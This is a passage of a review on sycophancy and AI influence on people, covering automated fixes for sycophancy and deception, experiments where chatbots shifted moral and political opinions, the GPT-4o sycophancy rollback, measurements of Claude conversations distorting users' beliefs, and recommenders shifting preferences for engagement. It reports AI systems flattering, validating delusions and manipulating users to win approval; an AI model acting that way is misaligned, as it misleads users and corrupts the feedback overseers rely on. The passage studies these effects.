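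For sycophancy, the agents tried to stop a model with about two billion parameters from giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. Nearly all their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For each of the ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. The agents' best methods beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. But each researcher had one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

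The improvement varied considerably. Anthropic, which took part in the study, reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on deception. On sycophancy, two runs that Chen and colleagues used to test parts of their system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

These searches work because the tests supply right answers that do not depend on a rater's approval, much as the blueprint did for the Minecraft assistant. But they leave the reward for agreement in place, so a developer who went on to train the repaired model on users' ratings might bring the sycophancy back. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning. A search can also fix only what its tests detect, and the standard sycophancy tests missed the model that misled 2 percent of its users. *Automated alignment is harder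 than you think* (2026) warns that where people cannot check the work reliably, automated research may produce convincing results with unnoticed errors.

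## Experiments on people: how interaction changes their judgements and feedback

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study rewarded bad advice because the researchers had written that reaction into them. Experiments with real participants can measure how people react to a machine. They can also show whether interaction changes people's values or only the answers they give, two effects that look alike to a learner.

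### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge the way a human model assumes they do, whereas designers usually try to adjust the model to match people. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid, much as Christiano and colleagues' participants compared clips of robots. The usual formula assumes that people prefer the clip that collects more reward, called *partial return*. A rival model assumes that they judge by *regret*, or how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available.

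Suppose each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50. The vehicle starts five moves from the destination. In clip A it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B it makes three moves towards the destination and picks up nothing, for a total of −3. A therefore has the higher partial return. But after A the vehicle is eight moves away, so its best possible final score is −1 − 8 + 50 = 41, while after B it is −3 − 2 + 50 = 45. B therefore has the lower regret. If a person judges by regret and picks B, a learner that assumes they judged by partial return will infer that coins have negative value.

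Everyone learned the point values first, so the researchers knew the reward function and could check each answer against both rules. The table compares untrained people with people the researchers steered towards the rule in question.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Answers that fit partial return | Answers that fit regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
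| Trained people to apply the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained them, then switched to a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

A real system could not display these quantities without already knowing the reward function. Training and rewording are practical, but most of these groups were very small. Untrained people already tended to judge by regret, so their judgements could shift less in that direction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out.

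The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect. In a later version of the game with random jumps, a question meant to steer people towards a third rule moved them significantly towards regret instead, so designers can't assume a new wording will have the effect they intend.

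A closer fit usually produced a better reward function. But the reward functions learned from people trained on partial return still performed poorly, even though these people followed that rule more often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the randomly generated clips, which left the reward function ambiguous under that rule.

#### Correcting an error or shaping the person

The question "Which do you prefer?" is ambiguous because a person could be judging either the outcome or the decision that led to it. Winning a lottery is better than losing it, for example, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. Telling people which judgement to report removes the ambiguity without changing their values.

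The researchers told one group that the better path was always the one with the higher score so far. When asked how often they agreed with this, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), the group averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for the group that learned the regret rule. Many people in the first group therefore gave answers they did not fully accept. This does no harm if the learner interprets the answers by the same rule, because the answers still depend on what the person values in each clip.

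Training that tells people what to value shapes them to suit the learner. If a company asks raters to judge a chatbot's answers on accuracy alone, they still make their own judgements of accuracy. If it instead teaches them that longer answers are better, the data will contain the company's preference, and the human model will fit the data more closely than before. Designers therefore cannot tell from a good fit whether training corrected people's feedback or shaped what they value. In the grid game, the researchers could tell the difference because they had set the point values. Elsewhere, designers would need other evidence of what people want, such as choices they make outside the rating task.

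People may also change their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which annotators adjusted their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted this behaviour, arguing that people who know a machine is learning will start to teach it. A system that treats such answers as plain opinions will misinterpret them.

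### Conversations that shifted opinions

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong, most of them students, rated the immorality of eight incidents from 1 to 9. One was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the incident again. For four of the incidents, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, a control chatbot discussed a neutral topic such as cats and dogs.

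| Ratings | People | Before | Straight after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues estimated the immediate effects at about 0.8 standard deviations for leniency and 1.6 for strictness. The further change over the next two weeks was not statistically significant.

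The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which makes the results harder to interpret. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them (regression to the mean). This effect doesn't explain the immediate shift, because control ratings that started above or below 5 did not change significantly during the conversation. Over the following two weeks, however, control ratings that had started above 5 did fall. Teng and colleagues show that the persuaded ratings held steady over that period, but they do not compare the total change since the first rating with that of controls who started from a similar point. The control chatbot also never discussed the incidents, and a balanced discussion of them might have drawn extreme ratings towards the middle as well.

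Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, used a better control for this purpose, a neutral chatbot that discussed the same subject. They asked 336 Americans to rate their support for defence spending from 1 to 8 before and after a conversation of at least six exchanges. Two other chatbots argued for higher or lower spending, and both appealed to fiscal conservatism. Average support rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that argued for higher spending, fell by 0.44 with the one that argued for lower spending and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Relative to the neutral chatbot, the one that argued for higher spending raised support by 0.43 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The change in support with the chatbot that argued for lower spending did not differ significantly from the change with the neutral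 one.

Wise and colleagues conclude that framing an issue around values is enough to influence people. But they also instructed the two chatbots that used this framing to persuade, and they did not test a chatbot that tried to persuade without it. They also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from a chatbot whose values clash with theirs, but their figures give this little support. After talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted more spending, but so did 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one. Most of the liberals they describe as resisting the case for higher spending did not change their answer.

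#### Influence without instructions to persuade

A language model can shift people's opinions even if nobody prompts it to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), people read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that 1,912 participants read either GPT-4o's default summaries or the Wikipedia entries, while others read deliberately slanted summaries. Readers of the default summaries expressed more liberal opinions about the events than Wikipedia readers, by a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale. Summaries with a liberal slant had a similar effect on readers of all political views, but those with a conservative slant had a significant effect only on conservatives.

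Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found the same kind of drift in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had not gone far enough (0) or had gone too far (10). Some then talked for about ten minutes to GPT-4o, which was not instructed to persuade them, while a control group recorded their own views. With no assigned position, the chatbot moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", relative to the controls. It moved them 0.96 points in that direction when told to hold that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when told to hold the opposite one.

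The chatbot was sycophantic in about nine in ten conversations, meaning that it reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge to it, either by agreeing or by consistently softening and deflecting its disagreement. Sycophancy was not associated with how far opinions moved, but people in sycophantic conversations felt more agreement with the chatbot, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive. The lack of association is weak evidence about sycophancy's effect on opinions, because only a small minority of conversations lacked sycophancy and the researchers did not assign it at random. People found the three chatbots about equally persuasive, even though the chatbots shifted opinions by different amounts. Participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment likewise rated the persuading chatbot as no more convincing than the one that chatted about pets. A developer who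 relied on ratings like these would not learn how far a system had moved its users.

### The study in which people barely moved

Jiang, Guo and colleagues got a different result in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, which used 266 American participants and 50 everyday controversies. Each participant debated one topic for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o that began on the opposite side. A control group instead read an opposing statement and could search the web. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after the debate and 0.75 in the control group. The difference, 0.12 after adjusting for topic, was not significant. For chatbots that had personal information about the participant, the difference was 0.18, which was also not significant.

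The chatbots moved much further. The researchers had the model rate its own position after each conversation, and it had shifted by 1.19 points on average, or 1.48 with personal information. The average gap between person and chatbot fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot moved towards the person's position.

#### Why the results differ

The experiments asked different questions, as their comparison groups show.

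| Study | Contact with the AI | Told to persuade? | Comparison group | Difference from comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Five-minute chat | Yes | Chat about something else | About 0.5 points (leniency) and 1.3 (strictness) out of 9 |
| Wise and colleagues | At least six exchanges | Yes | Neutral chat about the same subject | 0.43 points out of 8 (more spending); not significant (less) |
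| Shu and colleagues | Reading a summary | No | Wikipedia | A few tenths of a point out of 5 |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Ten-minute spoken chat | No | Recording one's own views | 0.37 to 0.96 points on a scale of 0 to 10 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Debate of ten minutes or more | No, but told to oppose | Opposing statement and web search | 0.12 points out of 5, not significant |

Jiang and colleagues compared a debate with a written argument for the same side, and the control group's opinions changed too. Their result therefore shows that the debate added little to the effect of reading, thinking and searching, not that people ignored what they heard. This can't fully explain the result, because beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarises an experiment in which an AI writing assistant influenced people more than similar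 suggestions did as static text. Most of those people did not notice the influence, and warning them did not reduce it.

Jiang and colleagues also measured the size of each change but not its direction, which can hide an effect. Suppose that without a chatbot, everyone's answer moves by one point between two surveys, half up and half down. If a chatbot gets three quarters of them to move towards its side, the average opinion shifts by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points. The average size of the change is still 1, so an experiment that measured only the size would find no effect.

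Their estimate was also imprecise. Given its standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.46 points. The upper end is about 0.4 standard deviations, as large as the effect Wise and colleagues found.

The choice of topic probably contributed to this pattern. Teng and colleagues picked incidents that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move in either direction. Jiang and colleagues picked familiar, emotionally engaging issues, on which people may hold firmer views. In Frantzi and colleagues' study, the chatbot argued less directly against feminism than for it, and avoided most objections from users who disagreed. Length does not explain the pattern, because the longest required conversations had the smallest measured effect. Instructions to persuade may strengthen the effect but do not seem necessary for it.

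### Changed information and changed values

None of these shifts is enough to show that a person's values changed, because support for a policy depends both on what people expect it to do and on how much they care about the results. Suppose a person believes extra defence spending has a 20 percent chance of preventing a war. They value preventing the war at 10, and the schools the money would otherwise fund at 3. Their support is 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so they oppose the increase.

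A chatbot could win their support by convincing them that the chance is 40 percent, which gives 0.4 × 10 − 3 = +1. It could also leave their estimate at 20 percent and persuade them to value preventing the war at 20, which again gives 0.2 × 20 − 3 = +1. Both changes produce the same answer on a survey. An experimenter could distinguish the two changes by establishing that the chance really is 20 percent and asking again. Support would return to −1 in the first case and stay at +1 in the second.

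The experiments on moral judgement and defence spending did not include such a test, but both contain some indirect evidence. Wise and colleagues also asked about five other areas of spending, including national security, and found no significant effect on any of them. If the chatbots had changed how much people valued security or thrift in general, some of those answers would probably have changed too. Teng and colleagues found no consistent change in how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. They had instructed their chatbot to raise considerations such as foreseeable harm or pressure on the person involved. These may have changed what participants imagined had happened in a one-sentence story, rather than which acts they consider wrong. The new ratings lasted two weeks, but this doesn't show which of the two changed, because people can remember information for that long too.

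For the history summaries, information is the more natural explanation, because they were accurate and differed from Wikipedia in emphasis. Shaheen and colleagues' slippery-ground trial came closer to separating the two explanations, because the researchers held the goal fixed and measured people's estimates of the risk.

A value learner needs to distinguish changes in a person's beliefs from changes in their values. If a conversation has only given someone better information, the learner can keep its estimate of θ and revise its estimate of what the person believes. If the conversation has changed their values, the learner has to choose between the old and new values, like Alice's assistant.

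### Deliberation as a standard

A rule against all influence would also forbid an AI system from telling people useful facts. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging an AI system's influence by comparing it with that of *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. The organisers measure opinions before and after. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which opinions are right, because it specifies an acceptable process.

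Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as tax, energy, voting and the design of chatbots. They had 4,088 people discuss one of 12 topics with one of six models, or talk about travel instead. Individual opinions on the assigned topic moved by an average of about 1 point on a scale of 0 to 10. Across proposals, the average shifts tended to go in the same direction as the shifts in the polls, an association not found among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects.

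The conversations differed from the polls, however, in their effect on polarisation. On the US policy questions, the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it almost unchanged (+0.03). The spread of individual opinions shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. So a system can match the polls on average while affecting individuals differently.

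In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, but say they are not sure. They warn developers against training systems to match the polls, because a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They see a missing or negative association as cause for concern and a positive one as only partial reassurance. The standard also assumes that the polls change minds mainly through information and reflection, and that another random sample would have shifted in a similar way.

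Deliberative polls suit public questions, on which an organiser can assemble experts and balanced material. They help less with Alice's diet or Diana's exercise, where the relevant values are one person's own. Still, Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence lacked a concrete baseline other than leaving people alone, and deliberative polling is an example of one.

### Machines that also learn from the people they influence

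The chatbots in the conversation experiments were not being trained on the people they influenced. Those in Jiang and colleagues' debates adapted to the user, but only within a single conversation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted reward functions to their participants' answers, but the researchers themselves had changed those answers, and the fitted systems never interacted with the participants again. The experiments therefore show separately that machines can change people's judgements and that changes in people's answers affect what a machine learns. They leave open whether a machine that both influenced people and learned from them would drift towards values that are easy to satisfy.

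Testing that would require an experiment with several rounds. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that is repeatedly trained on its users' ratings or to one that is kept fixed, and measure what participants want outside the conversations. If the first group's values drifted further than the second's, and in a direction that raised the chatbot's ratings, the cause would be the feedback loop rather than ordinary persuasion.

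An experiment by Glickman and Sharot (2024), which Wise and colleagues describe, connects learning from people with influence over them. Algorithms trained on slightly biased human judgements became biased themselves, and people who then interacted with them repeatedly became more biased over time. Accurate algorithms made people more accurate, and participants often underestimated the algorithms' influence. Researchers could score these judgements for accuracy, but they have no such score for values, so a similar drift in values would be harder to recognise as an error.

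## Observation: feedback and influence in systems in use

Companies train chatbots and social media feeds on the reactions of people whom those systems have already influenced, a loop that the laboratory experiments left out. Records of such systems can cover millions of conversations, but they seldom include a comparison group or a measure of what users valued beforehand.

### The GPT-4o update

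In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within days, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. OpenAI finishes its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened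 its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the primary signal but 2 points higher on user feedback. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the agreeable answer's advantage is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

This is −0.4 at w = 0.2, so training favours candour, but +0.2 at w = 0.4, so training favours agreement, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

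#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

The company also ran an A/B test, which has a comparison group, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so this one partly measured the same kind of approval that the model had just been trained to get. OpenAI released the model based on these results, and later called that the wrong decision.

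The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and other signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. People's reactions had helped cause the problem, and they also helped reveal it.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to introduce an opt-in trial phase, offer more personalisation, and weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This last change should help with answers people come to regret, but not in a case like Alice's, where the assistant changes what satisfies her.

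#### What the case establishes

In a trial, users approved of a model that its developer withdrew days after releasing it. This is direct evidence that ratings can mislead a developer about the value of an answer, even with a comparison group and a very large user base.

The causes are less certain because OpenAI changed several things together and did not report an experiment that removed them one at a time. We therefore don't know how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The case also doesn't show that the model changed what anyone wanted. Its users may have liked agreement all along, and then the fault was a wrong human model, as in most of the training experiments. If the model first put people in a mood to approve, it was also influencing the ratings used to train it. We cannot tell which happened from the ratings alone.

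### Distorted beliefs, values and actions in Claude conversations

In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't report how often the model did harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure this for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, using 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland, their value judgements by pressuring them into ranking economic needs above nature, or their actions by drafting a public comment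 for them that misstates their position.

Readers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each distortion. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as regret or a decision based on a false belief.

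| What may be distorted | Example of a severe case | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to Claude systematically | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

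Severe cases are rare, but 0.076 percent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. Risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

In the cases that might distort beliefs, Claude more often validated what users already thought than invented anything. Users typically looked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Some came to believe in conspiracies and ended relationships as a result. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

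These percentages are rough, as Sharma and colleagues warn. The model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would pass that check. Sharma and colleagues also expect the measured rates of actual distortion to be too low, since people may regret something without returning to tell the chatbot.

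The "none found" result for value judgements is especially weak evidence. The method can detect such a distortion only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. People whose values had shifted might see nothing to regret, and detecting the shift would require knowing what they valued beforehand.

#### How users rated these conversations

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average for interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and for those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. It was well below average for interactions showing signs that users had acted or made judgements against their own values.

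This contrast fits the idea that people approve of such help until they see its results. However, nobody asked the same users to rate a conversation both at the time and later. The signs of distorted actions and value judgements often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings in those cases partly follow from the definition.

It is also unclear whether the distortion caused the high ratings. People who seek reassurance may rate generously whatever they receive, and the data do not show how they would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that if these interactions were obviously unpleasant for users, the ratings should have shown it.

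The potential for distortion became more common in rated interactions during the year and rose sharply around June 2025. A change in who gives ratings could produce such a trend. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 of the others are complaints about plain errors. If a better model halves the complaints, 20 of 750 conversations are worrying, and their share rises from 2 to 2.7 percent although their number stays the same. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. A shift towards riskier subjects does not fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within those subjects.

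A separate test suggests that the reward models used in training do not necessarily share the bias in raw ratings. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard Anthropic preference model to select the best one. The share of disempowering answers selected changed little as the number of candidates increased. Training with such a model would therefore neither strongly reinforce the behaviour nor eliminate it. OpenAI's primary signal had apparently done more to curb unwanted behaviour before the update weakened it.

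### What stored context does to agreement

A chatbot can also adapt to its user without further training, by keeping earlier messages or a summary of them. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied this with 38 American students, who used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation and sent 90 messages on average.

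The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, then asked five models about ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In each conflict, the forum's members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: without any context, with a student's full conversation, and with a short memory profile drawn from that conversation. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

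| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

Other results are evidence against the idea that the models learned what each student wanted to hear. Conversations about facts and writing tasks unrelated to the student also raised agreement, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have had more influence than the student's own messages. For the two models they checked, a better understanding of the student's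 personality was not associated with more agreement.

The students compared policy explanations that two of the models had written with and without access to the students' conversations. Access alone did not bring the explanations closer to a student's political views. But when a model had inferred those views very accurately, its explanations moved closer to them by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, compared with cases where it made no guess about them.

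Unlike the Claude records, this study compared each model's answers to the same questions with and without the context. It measured only those answers, not whether two weeks with the chatbot had changed the students' judgement, and the conflicts were not the students' own. The sample was small, and commercial memory features may work differently from the simple one the researchers built. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that context does not always increase agreement, which matters for OpenAI's plan to offer more personalisation.

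### Recommender systems

Recommender systems have both learned from people's behaviour and influenced it for much longer than chatbots have. Twitter, now X, introduced its feed algorithm in 2016. A feed that learns from clicks uses them as evidence of what people like, but it also selects what people can click on.

#### Estimating a shift before it happens

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that designers estimate how a new recommender would change its users before they release it. Their method has three steps:

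1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what people chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate each person's current preferences, so that a Boltzmann model of choice applied to those preferences predicts the next choice.
3. Simulate the new recommender: let it offer some items, predict the person's choice, add both to the record, and repeat.

The designers then compare the predicted preferences with a "safe" alternative. If u is a person's preferences and x the item they choose, the item's value to them is the product u · x. The distance between the two courses of development is

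D = Σ E[uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ],

where the sum runs over time. For example, an item worth 5 under the preferences that the recommender produced, but only 1 under the safe ones, adds 4 to the distance. The researchers used two safe alternatives, the person's starting preferences and those they would have developed if the feed had shown random items.

They tested the idea on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table scores the items that users chose under three recommenders.

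| Recommender trained for | Value by preferences at the time | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three scores over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement did best by the usual measure because it shifted users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. The items it led them to had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. Training on all three scores removed most of this effect but reduced engagement somewhat. When Carroll and colleagues replaced the true preferences with their network's estimates, the recommenders ranked the same, but the estimates made the manipulative one look better than it was.

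The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would be rewarded, so its results don't show that real platforms do this. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happens in practice. With real users, their method also needs a correct model of how preferences lead to choices, and click records don't contain the true preferences needed to check that model. A random feed also influences users, so the "natural" development of preferences it produces is only a rough baseline.

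#### Switching a real feed on and off

Field experiments avoid some of these problems by assigning feeds at random and asking people about their opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. They detected no effect on political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed less content from like-minded sources also detected no effect on these attitudes.

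In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who were already using it had no significant effect on their views. Neither switch changed party loyalty or *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

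The researchers found that the accounts people followed likely explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. They would keep seeing posts from these accounts even in a chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off likewise kept the accounts they had chosen under its influence. Finding no effect from switching it off therefore doesn't show that the algorithm never had an effect.

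This matters for any system that treats the accounts people follow as evidence of their interests. The follows were voluntary, but they depended partly on what the feed had shown. A system that ignored this would attribute some of its own past influence to the user's prior taste. The experiment does not show that X's algorithm promoted these accounts because doing so made people easier to engage. A platform can also favour content for its owner's reasons, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the results depend on the owner's preferences.

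The evidence has other limits. People had chosen their original feed, and only 24 percent were using the chronological one. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but people who chose the chronological feed may still have reacted differently to the algorithm for reasons nobody recorded. The surveys asked about policy priorities, the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine only at the end. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison of group averages, but without earlier answers nobody can tell which individuals changed their minds. As in the chatbot experiments, new information could explain the change even if people's values stayed the same.

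#### Six months of different rankings

Researchers can also change the ranking themselves. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up, one added news from reliable sources, and others replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or challenge stereotypes about them.

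Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards each party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

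These are small changes for six months of treatment. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the normal ranking on their phones, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking. The sample was also selective. The analysis included only those of the 17,095 people who installed the extension who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey, and 62 percent of them leaned Democratic. The final survey received only 3,739 responses, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

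*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X that varied how many posts 1,256 people saw expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. Neither group's rate of reposting or favouriting posts changed significantly. A recommender learning only from reposts and favourites would probably have missed the change in feeling that the surveys detected.
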